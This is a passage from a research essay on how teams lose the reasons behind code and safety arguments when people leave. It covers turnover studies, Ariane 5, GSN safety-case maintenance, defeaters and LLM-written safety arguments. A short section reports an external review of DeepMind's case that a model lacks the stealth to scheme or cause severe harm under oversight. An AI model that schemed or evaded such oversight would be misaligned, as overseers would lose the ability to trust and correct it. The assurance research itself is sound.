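The next step is to remove developers one at a time, starting with whoever has the most files, until fewer than half of the project's files still have an author. The number of developers removed is the truck factor. If Ana is the only author of 6 files out of 10, only 4 files still have an author after she leaves, so the truck factor is 1. If the 10 files are instead split among three developers, with 4, 3 and 3 files each, 6 files still have an author after the first developer leaves and 3 after the second, so the truck factor is 2.

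The halfway mark is an assumption. Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers from 67 projects about the results. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but only 53% of answers were at least partly positive about the truck factor itself. It seems easier to identify who wrote a program than to predict what would happen without them.

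The truck factor can also depend heavily on which files the researcher counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes from its users, and 2 when it didn't.

Counting the pages each person wrote in a safety case would have the same problem. At the invented company, a colleague could have written nine-tenths of the document, and the author would still have been the only person who knew where the 40% limit came from.

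### How often do projects lose everyone who matters?

Two studies used this method to measure how often open-source projects lose all their core developers, meaning everyone included in the truck factor. They counted a project as surviving if at least one new core developer later took over.

| | Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* | Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth* |
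|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| How they chose them | The 500 with the most stars in each of six programming languages, less about a third that failed further checks | At least 20 stars, 10 contributors and two years of history |
| Lost all core developers | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived the loss | 128 (41% of those) | 8,849 (27% of those) |

On these figures, about 10% of projects in the 2019 study lost their core developers and never replaced them, compared with about 65% in the 2024 study.

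Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of projects. Stars are public bookmarks on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, so the 2019 sample consists of some of the most popular software there. Popular projects have more users who might step in, and the researchers also removed any labeled "unmaintained". Nourry and colleagues wanted to study ordinary projects, many of which are small and rely on one person.

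The two teams also seem to have defined leaving differently. In the 2019 study, a developer had left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one, so a project where everybody stopped on the same day would not count as a loss. Nourry and colleagues describe a simpler rule, under which a developer had left after a year without commits. A project that everyone had abandoned or finished would then count as a loss. If they used that rule, the 90% includes many projects that stopped, not just projects that carried on without their experts.

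A rule that counts inactive developers as having left will also count some who are only taking a break. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (Calefato, Gerosa and colleagues, 2021) found that all the core developers it studied in 18 open-source organizations took breaks. About 45% had at some point disengaged completely for at least a year, and those developers still had a 21% to 26% chance of becoming active again. Some of the others had stopped writing code but were still reviewing other people's.

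Neither rate applies directly to a company, which can pay someone to take over. Two of the 33 new core developers who answered a survey by Avelino and colleagues said that a company backed their project. But an appointed successor may start with less knowledge than a volunteer. Just over half of the respondents who gave a reason had taken over because they already used the software, so they knew what it was supposed to do and noticed when it didn't do it. In 86% of the rescued projects, a single new core developer took over, so the project again depended on very few people.

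Survival also shows only that somebody new now writes much of the code, not that this person knows why the old code is the way it is. The successor at the invented company, who reran the test and recorded a pass, would have counted as evidence of survival.

### Do departures cause defects?

A better test of lost knowledge is whether the software gets worse. In a 2010 study of one large project, Audris Mockus compared measures of organizational change, such as recent departures and arrivals, with the probability that customers would report a defect. Aranda (2011) summarizes the results in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Recent departures were associated with a higher probability of defects, but arrivals were not, perhaps because newcomers got simple tasks. All the measures of organizational change together explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the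 code was, so departures alone explained less. The technical complexity of the code mattered more than organizational change.

When Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015), they got the opposite result. After they adjusted for the number of people sharing each part of the code, both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects, which they had not expected. They point out that Mockus's project belonged to Avaya, a telecommunications company that was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time, whereas Chrome was growing fast.

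The circumstances in which developers leave may matter more than the departures themselves. Layoffs can leave the remaining staff overworked and demoralized, and managers may cut testing at the same time. These conditions could cause defects even if the people who left had written everything down. A developer who leaves a growing team may have several colleagues who know the same code.

Foucault, Palyart and colleagues collected their data more carefully in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*. They studied five open-source projects and identified bug fixes by hand because the best automatic methods were wrong too often. They divided each project into modules and measured how much of the recent work on each module came from people who then left, from newcomers, and from people who stayed. Then they checked which modules needed the most bug fixes for their size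 after a release.

They report each correlation as a range, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For newcomers, the range was entirely above zero in three of the five projects, for example 0.30 to 0.75 in Jenkins, a tool for testing and releasing software. For people who left, the range included zero in all five.

| | Software | Departures | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus, in Aranda's summary | One large project at Avaya | More defects | No increase |
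| Donadelli and colleagues | Chrome | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
| Foucault and colleagues | Five open-source projects | No clear relationship | More bug fixes in three projects |

The projects in the last study had only 23 to 60 modules each, so the ranges were too wide to show that departures are harmless. In Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the range for departures ran from −0.3 to 0.7, which is consistent with anything from a mild benefit to serious harm. In four of the five projects, more work by people who stayed also went with more bug fixes, so the newcomer result may only reflect that busy modules need more fixes whoever works on them. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate these effects statistically but did not get usable results.

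The three studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. If departures always did great damage to software, all three should have found harm. The harm probably depends on who leaves and how many others know the same code, and counts of leavers are a poor measure of either.

### Who takes over the abandoned code?

Rigby, Zhou and colleagues measured the loss more directly in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* by counting abandoned files. They assigned each line of code to the last person who had changed it and called a file abandoned when people who had left owned at least 90% of its lines. They counted newly abandoned files each quarter at Chrome and in a project at Avaya.

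The Avaya project's losses varied widely from quarter to quarter. It lost an average of 209 files a quarter, with a median of 130, but the expected loss in the worst 5% of quarters was 797 files, or 3.8 times the average. The researchers borrowed this calculation from banks, which use it to estimate how bad a rare loss could be.

The figure of 797 is less reliable than it looks. Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* reports that the researchers had only eight quarters of data from Avaya. The worst 5% of eight quarters is less than half a quarter, so the estimate depends on the curve they fitted to those eight points. But Nassif and Robillard found the same general pattern when they repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects. The average loss in the worst 5% of quarters was between 1.9 and 11.4 times the ordinary average.

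Rigby and colleagues also found that simple truck factor estimates exaggerate the danger. They simulated thousands of departures of randomly chosen developers, and these usually did more damage than the real departures. One likely explanation is that people who have written a lot of the code are less likely to leave. Nassif and Robillard found the same in most of their projects, but not in Linux. These results are reassuring about the average departure, but not about a project whose main author resigns.

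Experienced colleagues usually took over the abandoned files. Wilson (2021) reports in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, a review of the research, that 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya had been there for at least a year, as had 54% at Chrome. Hiring a replacement is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a second person who already knows the area. The researchers also suggested successors based on who had worked on related files, and picked the right person 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome. They estimated that having successors could reduce the expected loss by up to 15%.

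In seven of the eight projects that Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of abandoned files went two years or more without another developer taking them over. An abandoned file can be harmless if it works and needs no changes.

### What the commits leave out

All these studies treat writing code as a sign of understanding it. But the last person to change a line may only have corrected its spacing, and a colleague who reviewed every change may understand the design best without having any lines attributed to them. Nassif and Robillard acknowledge this, and also that their method counts a line containing only a bracket the same as a line that does something important.

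Data on what developers discuss, rather than what they change, can fix part of the problem. In *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams*, Shafiq, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues (2022) sorted the text of 300,000 reported issues and 1.3 million comments from 518 open-source projects into topics, then tracked who dealt with each topic. When a key person left, the team's familiarity with that person's topics tended to drop. This method can include a reviewer who never writes code, but it shows only that somebody talked about a subject.

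Both kinds of data mostly leave out the reasons behind a program. A commit shows that a developer set a limit to 40, and a good commit message may explain why. Commits rarely show that the developer tried 45 first, or which assumption would make 40 wrong if it failed.

Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies for *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* and collected 41 situations in which a team lost knowledge because someone left. One developer described things that the original team had left out of a program. The people who knew why had moved on, and their successors could not tell whether the omissions were deliberate. Others could see what the code did but not whether it was supposed to do that, so when a customer complained, they did not know whether the complaint was justified.

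The interviews also show that counting the people who leave can be misleading. Some former employees remained helpful, including a retiree who finally had time to write down what he knew. But people who had only moved to another team could be as little help as if they had left the company. One developer asked a colleague about a feature the colleague had built and was told, "I'm so sorry I don't remember at all." At one company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours a month, and the team forgot things it had never documented, even though nobody had left.

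Documents helped less than they might have. In some cases the company had deleted recordings along with the leaver's other files, and in others staff needed an expert to find the right document. Some developers could have contacted a former colleague but felt uncomfortable doing so, as the laser builders in Collins's study apparently did. One manager took notes during a handover but later had to work out what he had meant, because he had never run the program himself.

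One executive did better by asking a departing developer to pick out past changes that covered all the relevant code and walk him through them. The team then used those changes as a model. Naur's account would suggest a similar handover.

These interviews can't show how common such problems are. Robillard found participants through personal contacts and asked them beforehand for examples of missing knowledge, so he was bound to hear about it. All the accounts of guessing what code was for came from one software maintenance department at a large multinational. But the interviews explain why the statistics are so inconsistent. Two departures that look identical in the commit history can have very different effects, depending on whether the person who left still answers questions and whether anyone else knew the reasons behind the code.

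### Ariane 5: a reason in the wrong place

The best-documented case of a lost reason in software is the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the failure to software from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

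Ariane 5 had two identical units that measured its position and movement, one as a backup for the other. Each ran a program that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards. On Ariane 4, this let engineers restart a countdown quickly after a late interruption. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept the feature because it had worked well and they saw no reason to change it.

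The program converted one of its values, the horizontal bias, from a format that can hold very large numbers to one that goes no higher than 32,767. The value depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 picked up about five times faster than Ariane 4, and it became too big to convert. The program treated this as an equipment fault and shut the unit down. The backup had already failed in the same way because it ran the same software. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

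The developers had known that such a conversion could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk and protected four with extra code. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They justified this on the grounds that these three values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This proved true in flight for Ariane 4.

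There was a reason for leaving three of the variables unprotected, and several project partners had agreed to it. But the Inquiry Board found no reference to it in the code. It was in the project's documents, and there were so many of these that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it. An engineer reading the program would have seen four protected variables and three unprotected ones, with nothing to explain the difference.

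The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, which probably mattered at least as much as the missing reference. An engineer who found the justification would still have needed the new trajectory to see that the margin no longer existed. A realistic test of the unit with that trajectory would have exposed the fault even if nobody remembered the justification, but nobody ran one.

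As on the Cambrian lines, engineers had reused earlier work without checking that it suited the new system, and the link between a decision and its reason was lost. The inquiry did not blame staff turnover, and the people who made the decision may well still have been working on the project.

In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board asked the space agency to find every implicit assumption about input values in the code and its justification documents, and to check each one against the limits on how the equipment could be used. It also wanted engineers to give the justification documents the same attention as the code and to keep the two more consistent. Programmers test code every time they change it, but a justification can go out of date without producing an error message, so to give it equal attention, somebody would have to review it whenever the code or its surroundings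 changed.

### When AI wrote the code

In all of these cases, somebody once knew why the code was written as it was. That may not be true of code from an AI model, because a developer can ask for a program, check that it runs and add it to the project without learning how it works. The team then has a gap in its knowledge from the first day, even if nobody leaves. The commits list the developer as the author, so a truck factor calculation would count them as someone who understands the file.

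Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested part of this with a randomized trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

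How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who handed over most of the work scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked more questions. Only the overall comparison between the groups was randomized.

The trial measured how well people understood a library right after a short task, not whether they could maintain a program a year later. It also compared people who had used AI with people who had written the code themselves. Someone who inherits a safety test from a departed colleague didn't write it either, and might understand it no better than if an AI model had written it. An AI model can still answer questions about the code, although its explanation may be a plausible guess rather than the real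 reason the code was written that way.

A company could guard against this by asking developers to explain AI-written code, including what would make it fail, before they add it. The same check would suit AI-drafted safety cases, because an employee can sign a well-written argument without being able to defend it.

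## How can a safety argument be written so that others can maintain it?

Whoever inherits a safety argument has to work out which parts of it each change affects. This is hard with a long written report, where a claim and the assumption behind it can be a hundred pages apart. Many safety engineers therefore also draw the argument so readers can follow the links between its parts.

### Drawing the argument

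*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used diagram language for safety arguments. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a claim to the narrower claims below it. A circle holds a piece of evidence, called a solution. Context, assumptions and justifications go beside whatever they apply to. Arrows with solid heads lead from each claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context. A hollow diamond under a claim marks its support as unfinished.

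Here are two versions of the invented company's argument. The author recorded the source of the 40% limit in only one of them.

| Element | With the reasons | Without the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model is safe to release | The same |
| Strategy, below the main claim | A model this weak at breaking into networks cannot do serious harm | The same |
| Context, beside the strategy | The model version, the test, and the fact that users can attach tools | The same |
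| Assumption, beside the strategy | Danger starts at 50% | Missing |
| Assumption, beside the strategy | New tools add no more than 10 points | Missing |
| Test claim, below the strategy | The model scores below 40% | The same |
| Justification, beside the test claim | 50 − 10 = 40 | Missing |
| Evidence, below the test claim | The model scored 22% | The same |

Both versions are correct GSN, so someone who checks the version without the reasons will find a claim, a strategy, context and evidence, but no sign that anything is missing.

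### Tracing a change

Kelly and McDermid used these links to build a procedure for revising a safety case after a change. They mention six steps but number only five:

1. Recognize that something has happened that could undermine the argument, such as a design change, a new regulation or an unexpected failure.
2. Find the elements of the diagram that it calls into question, and put a cross over them.
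3. Follow the arrows to everything else that may be affected.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

Step 3 has two rules. When a claim, strategy or piece of evidence changes, the engineer checks everything it supports, everything that supports it, and its context. When an assumption or other context changes, the engineer checks the element it is attached to and everything below that element, because lower elements inherit the context. If any of these elements also has to change, the first rule applies to it, so the effects can spread upwards.

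These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify everything a change might affect, and the engineer decides what it does affect. When the engineer decides that a change has no impact, Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason so that later readers can check it.

In their example, a computer must shut down a nuclear reactor within 5 seconds. Two separate arguments support the claim that it does: an analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest time in tests was 2.4 seconds. The engineers then discover a flaw in the tool they used for the analysis, so they cross out the analysis on the diagram of the argument. The tests still support the 5-second claim with time to spare, so the engineers can correct the tool and repeat the analysis. The diagram also shows that the analysis assumes certain instruction times, which must still be right when they repeat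 it. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they update that figure and the 5-second claim still holds.

### The same change with and without the reasons

At the invented company, new tools appear and the successor repeats the test with them attached. The model now scores 37%.

Suppose first that the author recorded her reasons. The successor crosses out the old test result and the assumption about new tools, because the tools added 15 points and the assumption allows only 10. That assumption sits beside the strategy, so the strategy and everything below it need checking. The test claim is still true, since 37% is below 40%. But the justification shows that the 40% limit was the 50% danger point minus 10, and the 10 is now too small, so the argument no longer supports the main claim. The successor also checks the danger point, finds that the new tools don't affect it, and records this.

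To repair the argument, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the engineer can weaken the claim, restrict the context or find more evidence. Lowering the limit to 35% would correct the arithmetic, but the model would fail. The successor has no new evidence about where danger starts, but the company could restrict the context by allowing only tools it has already tested.

The successor then works down from the top of the argument. The main claim becomes that the model is safe to release with approved tools. A new assumption, that users cannot attach other tools, replaces the 10-point allowance. The limit can then rise towards 50%, less some allowance for errors in the test, so 37% may pass. The successor has to repeat the procedure for the new assumption, because the repair depends on it. If users can easily get around the restriction, the company needs another safeguard or has to withdraw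 the model.

Now suppose the author left out her reasons. The successor runs the same test, gets the same 37%, and can cross out only the old test result. That result supports the claim that the model scores below 40%, which is still true, so the successor finds nothing to repair and stops. Following the advice to explain such decisions, the successor writes "no impact, because 37% is below 40%", and the next reader will probably take this note as a sign of careful maintenance.

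The successor followed the procedure correctly both times. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the procedure works only to the extent that the diagram matches the full safety case. An assumption that nobody recorded appears in neither the diagram nor the safety case.

They also recommend building in safety margins, which they compare to a car's "crumple zone" because a margin absorbs a change before it affects the claims above. The author's 10 points were such a margin, but without the reasons, nobody noticed that the change had used it up. Requiring a justification beside every limit takes little effort and offers some protection. The successor still wouldn't know where 40% came from, but would easily see that the justification was missing.

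### Writing down the doubts

An author usually knows more ways her argument could fail than she writes down. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers often deal with these doubts implicitly, by questioning their own arguments as they go. When those engineers leave, the organization can lose both the doubts and the answers to them.

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, which would look like this at the invented company:

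| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Outsiders have used the model to break into a company's network |
| Undermining | The evidence | The score changes when someone rewords the instructions |
| Undercutting | The reasoning | New tools may add more than 10 points, so a score below 40% may not be low enough |

The undercutting defeater is the missing assumption rephrased as a doubt. An author who takes her 10-point allowance for granted may never think to list it as an assumption, but might well mention it if a colleague asks how the argument could fail.

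In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat a systematic search for defeaters as central to writing safety cases. They also recommend countercases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to AI. The team must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and the main claim lacks support until every defeater has been dealt with. New defeaters can appear after release, so the team also needs a way to handle the most serious ones first.

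A successor could use a list of accepted doubts to see where the argument is weak. But a team required to keep such a list may be tempted to accept doubts too easily, or not to look for difficult ones. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) calls this "defeater hacking", in which people choose which doubts to record so that the argument looks robust.

Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 requirements for what the card should include, such as who raised the doubt, what would trigger it, what the team did about it and what risk remains. In one example, a drone uses several sensors to avoid other aircraft, and its safety argument is based on the assumption that more sensors make detection more reliable. The card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors, that glare or partial cloud can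 trigger this, and that the proposed fix isn't available on every drone.

They recommend trying the cards first where separate teams develop and maintain a system, and say the cards can reduce the knowledge lost through turnover. That is plausible, but they demonstrated the cards on only two examples and did not test whether a new team did better with them. For privacy, the cards record contributors' expertise but not their names, so a successor would learn that a perception specialist raised the doubt but not whom to contact about it.

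### Why engineers leave out their reasons

A defeater card partly records design rationale, the reasons engineers chose one option and rejected others. The invented author could have written her card in a few lines: "Limit set at 40%. Considered 45%, but earlier tools added up to 8 points and I wanted some room. Reconsider if any tool adds more than 10, or if the danger point moves." The last sentence is probably the most useful to a successor, because it gives the conditions for reopening the decision.

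Engineers have several reasons for not keeping such records. The author does the work now, usually close to a deadline, while someone else may benefit years later. She also can't tell which of her many small decisions a successor will question. Gohar and colleagues concede that complete records take a lot of time, and recommend recording the critical information rather than everything. Putting it all in the argument diagram soon makes the diagram too cluttered to read.

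Authors also misjudge what their readers know. Yu and colleagues describe Kelly's warning that authors may expect reviewers to know the system as well as its developers do, which most reviewers don't. An author whose colleagues remember why the limit is 40% has little reason to think the number needs explaining.

A company can reduce the work by asking for reasons only where a wrong guess would matter, such as for limits, excluded hazards and rejected tests. It can also ask for them when the author makes the decision, because by the time she resigns she may no longer remember why she rejected 45%.

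### Dividing the argument and watching its assumptions

Large safety cases are easier to revise when they are divided into modules, each with a list of its claims and what it relies on from other modules. At the invented company, one team could own the claim about where danger starts, another could own the test, and the release argument would rely on both. If the first team lowered the danger point to 42%, it would see from the listed dependencies that it had to warn whoever owned the limit, which would have to fall to 32%. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that engineers developed modular safety cases to cope with change and growing complexity, but that wider adoption remains an open question.

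A company can also measure whether an assumption still holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a safety claim has failed. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes safety cases that rely on these indicators. The invented company could track how many points the best available tools add, with a warning at 7 and a mandatory review at 10. A 15-point gain would have triggered the review even though the model was still under its limit.

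But somebody has to know about the 10-point allowance to choose that indicator. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds that the indicators and their thresholds may need updating. A successor will therefore also need to know why the warning comes at 7.

Indicators can add precision to a vague promise to update a safety case. One AI developer states in its safety framework that it may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends the commitment but asks for more detail on what would count as necessary. The developer could provide that detail by naming a measurement and the threshold at which it would update the safety case.

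Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that engineers keep updating with evidence from the system's operation. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a version for frontier AI in 2024. Their version links the claims in the safety case to the current state of the AI system and uses safety performance indicators to show which claims may need revision. Software does part of the updating, but people still decide whether the argument holds.

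Safety arguments that others can maintain are useful for AI because models and their uses change so often. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) expects developers to revise their arguments as users discover new ways around safeguards, or as other steps towards causing harm become easier. Safety arguments for AI agents are even harder to maintain. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that an agent's code, prompts and tools can change faster than people can revise a safety case by hand, and that the agent may make some of these changes itself.

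Nobody has yet shown that dynamic safety cases work at this scale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists the obstacles, including more incoming evidence than a team can handle and a lack of common standards for managing it. A more modest proposal, in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), is to automatically rerun checks that need few resources and leave complex or high-stakes claims to people. At the invented company, software could repeat the hacking test whenever a new tool appeared, and a person would decide whether 40% was still the right limit.

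### How well does maintenance work in practice?

The best overview is *Safety Case Maintenance*, in which Cârlan, Gallina and Soima systematically reviewed research from 2000 to 2020. They found 65 papers describing 26 methods for keeping safety cases up to date. Engineers in industry were still doing this work by hand, which was expensive and prone to error.

Fifteen of the 26 methods found only the elements that a change affected directly and did not trace its effects through the rest of the argument. Nearly all of them could raise false alarms. Nine gave no guidance on updating the safety case once an engineer knew what was damaged. The methods that updated safety cases while a system was running handled only certain settings, not new hazards or requirements.

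The invented company's problem, a changed assumption about the conditions in which a system operates, is one that the published tools handled worst. Cârlan and colleagues knew of no method that addressed such a change, although they credited one platform with some support for it. An engineer had to check by hand every argument that depended on the assumption. Kelly and McDermid's rules do cover a changed assumption, but only after somebody has noticed the change and marked the assumption with a cross.

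*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes several newer methods. One applies only to a particular kind of argument about machine learning, and another still relies on people to weed out false alarms.

### Can people judge an argument they did not write?

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment in which people inherit an unfamiliar safety argument and have to revise it, but nobody appears to have published one. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) proposed a related test of whether aviation regulators could tell strong safety arguments from weak ones, but rated the chance of recruiting enough regulators as tiny. The test would also have required arguments already known to be strong or weak.

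Researchers could get around the second difficulty by planting faults. They could give two groups of engineers the invented company's argument, including the reasons for the limit in only one group's copy, then announce the 37% score and count how many in each group notice the problem. Employees of AI companies might be easier to recruit than regulators.

The closest real case is the outside review of Google DeepMind's inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond an early question about the main claim and DeepMind's chance to comment on their draft.

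They spent some of that time on questions about the argument's meaning that its authors could probably have answered in a sentence each. DeepMind had not defined the "severe harm" it was ruling out, so they chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory.

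The reviewers also found problems with the reasoning. DeepMind argued that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this argument. As a counterexample, they cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

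This suggests that capable strangers can find weaknesses in reasoning that the authors wrote down, but have to guess at what the authors left out. The evidence comes from one case with no comparison group, and the reviewers had to criticize the argument, not keep it up to date. Some of them had never worked on a safety case, which is encouraging for companies that need to train successors.

Experts may also disagree about which doubts are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 AI-written defeaters about a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The experts rated how well each defeater identified the flaw, its location and why it mattered.

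Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the experts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On the reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters, the experts agreed 56% of the time, when chance would have produced about 57%. If two experts disagree this much about the same list, a company probably shouldn't let one successor decide alone which doubts to dismiss.

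### Objections to safety cases

All these methods assume that a safety case is worth maintaining, but there is little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues, who work in the field, found that the main study of the question relied on interviews and earlier literature. They describe reports from successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

Better evidence would be expensive to gather, because serious accidents are rare and no company will develop the same aircraft twice to compare two ways of arguing that it is safe. Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the documents an aviation software standard already requires, tracking software-related safety incidents over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar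 software, such as a wheel-braking system, but could reduce incidents with an aircraft that taxis itself. If they are right, frontier AI should be among the systems that benefit most, because so much about it is new.

The most serious objection is confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. Habli and colleagues associate this kind of criticism with the safety researcher Nancy Leveson and consider it credible. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that searching for defeaters and writing countercases reduces the bias, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains. This should help, but the authors are still judging their own work. DeepMind's reviewers went further: they tried to show that the system was not safe, and worked out for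 themselves how it could cause severe harm.

Length is a more practical problem. Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search for the argument in such a long document may check its presentation instead of its reasoning. Diagrams and modules make the argument easier to find but don't shorten the supporting documents.

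Paperwork can also replace thought. Feakins and colleagues recall that Kelly, who helped to develop GSN, criticized "safety case shelf-ware" in 2008. Habli and colleagues reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Their reply is fair, but a successor who inherits shelf-ware still has to deal with it.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asks whether engineers produce good safety cases despite struggling to write them or because they struggle. If engineers come to understand their system through that struggle, much of the value stays with the people who did the writing. A successor who only reads the finished case will miss it, which is close to what Naur thought about programs. In that case, successors would do better to rebuild a small part of the argument before taking it over, and companies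 should be wary of letting AI do the writing.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can produce a plausible safety argument in minutes. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that this is useful. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested how well the models performed, and concluded that none had demonstrated that the idea works.

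Some of the tests asked models questions about GSN whose answers are in online manuals. Others compared a model's output with published examples, which the model might have seen in training. In one of these, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. The examples were also small and academic, and they omitted much of what a real safety case needs. Graydon and Lehman warn that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people can supervise one.

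Models have also been inconsistent reviewers. Yu and colleagues collected 960 reviews by asking four models to review four safety arguments, using three kinds of prompt and four review criteria, with five runs of each combination. The models often gave similar average scores, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with kappa values from −0.16 to 0.15.

One assessor then judged the reviews. When the models had step-by-step instructions, most of their reviews were informative and fairly coherent, but they sometimes referred to elements that did not exist. In the argument for a medical infusion pump, two claims had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence when one had it. The models found at least half of the duplicate labels. They did not reliably notice claims that the authors had marked as unfinished, which is more worrying because the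 warning was in the diagram.

The four models, which also included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Missing information is harder to fix. The models flagged evidence as inadequate when it was in documents that the researchers could not give them, and even a better model would not have the reason for a 40% limit if nobody had written it down. One of the best uses for these systems may be to generate questions for an author about every unexplained number while she still works at the organization.

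Models can also sort the doubts that other models produce. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to rate defeaters and report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. But they trained it on the defeaters that the two experts agreed on, which were probably the easier ones. A high score shows that the program can imitate the experts, but doesn't show that it can identify which doubts would matter in an accident.

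*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a larger test at Idaho National Laboratory, in which a Microsoft tool will draft the preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility. Specialists who did not write the approved human version will compare the two, and government staff will later carry out a mock review of an AI-written version. The incentive to save time is strong, since the American nuclear regulator's review of one reactor design, from the company NuScale, took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. The researchers think such tools could cut the time for writing and review by up to half, but they have not yet reported results.

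The plan includes some sensible protections, such as tracing each passage to its source and checking whether the tool gives consistent answers. However, the analysts and engineers who produced the original analysis will help the team choose the source documents for each section, so even an excellent result would not show whether the tool could do the job after those people had left.

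## How often do the people behind frontier AI safety arguments leave?

The available figures don't show how long safety staff stay at frontier AI developers, because none of them counts those staff separately. They cover whole companies, or all of a company's researchers and engineers, and many come from an investor's analysis of public LinkedIn profiles. Tenure matters because a company whose safety staff stayed for twenty years could manage with fewer written reasons than one whose staff left after two.

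### How many people stay

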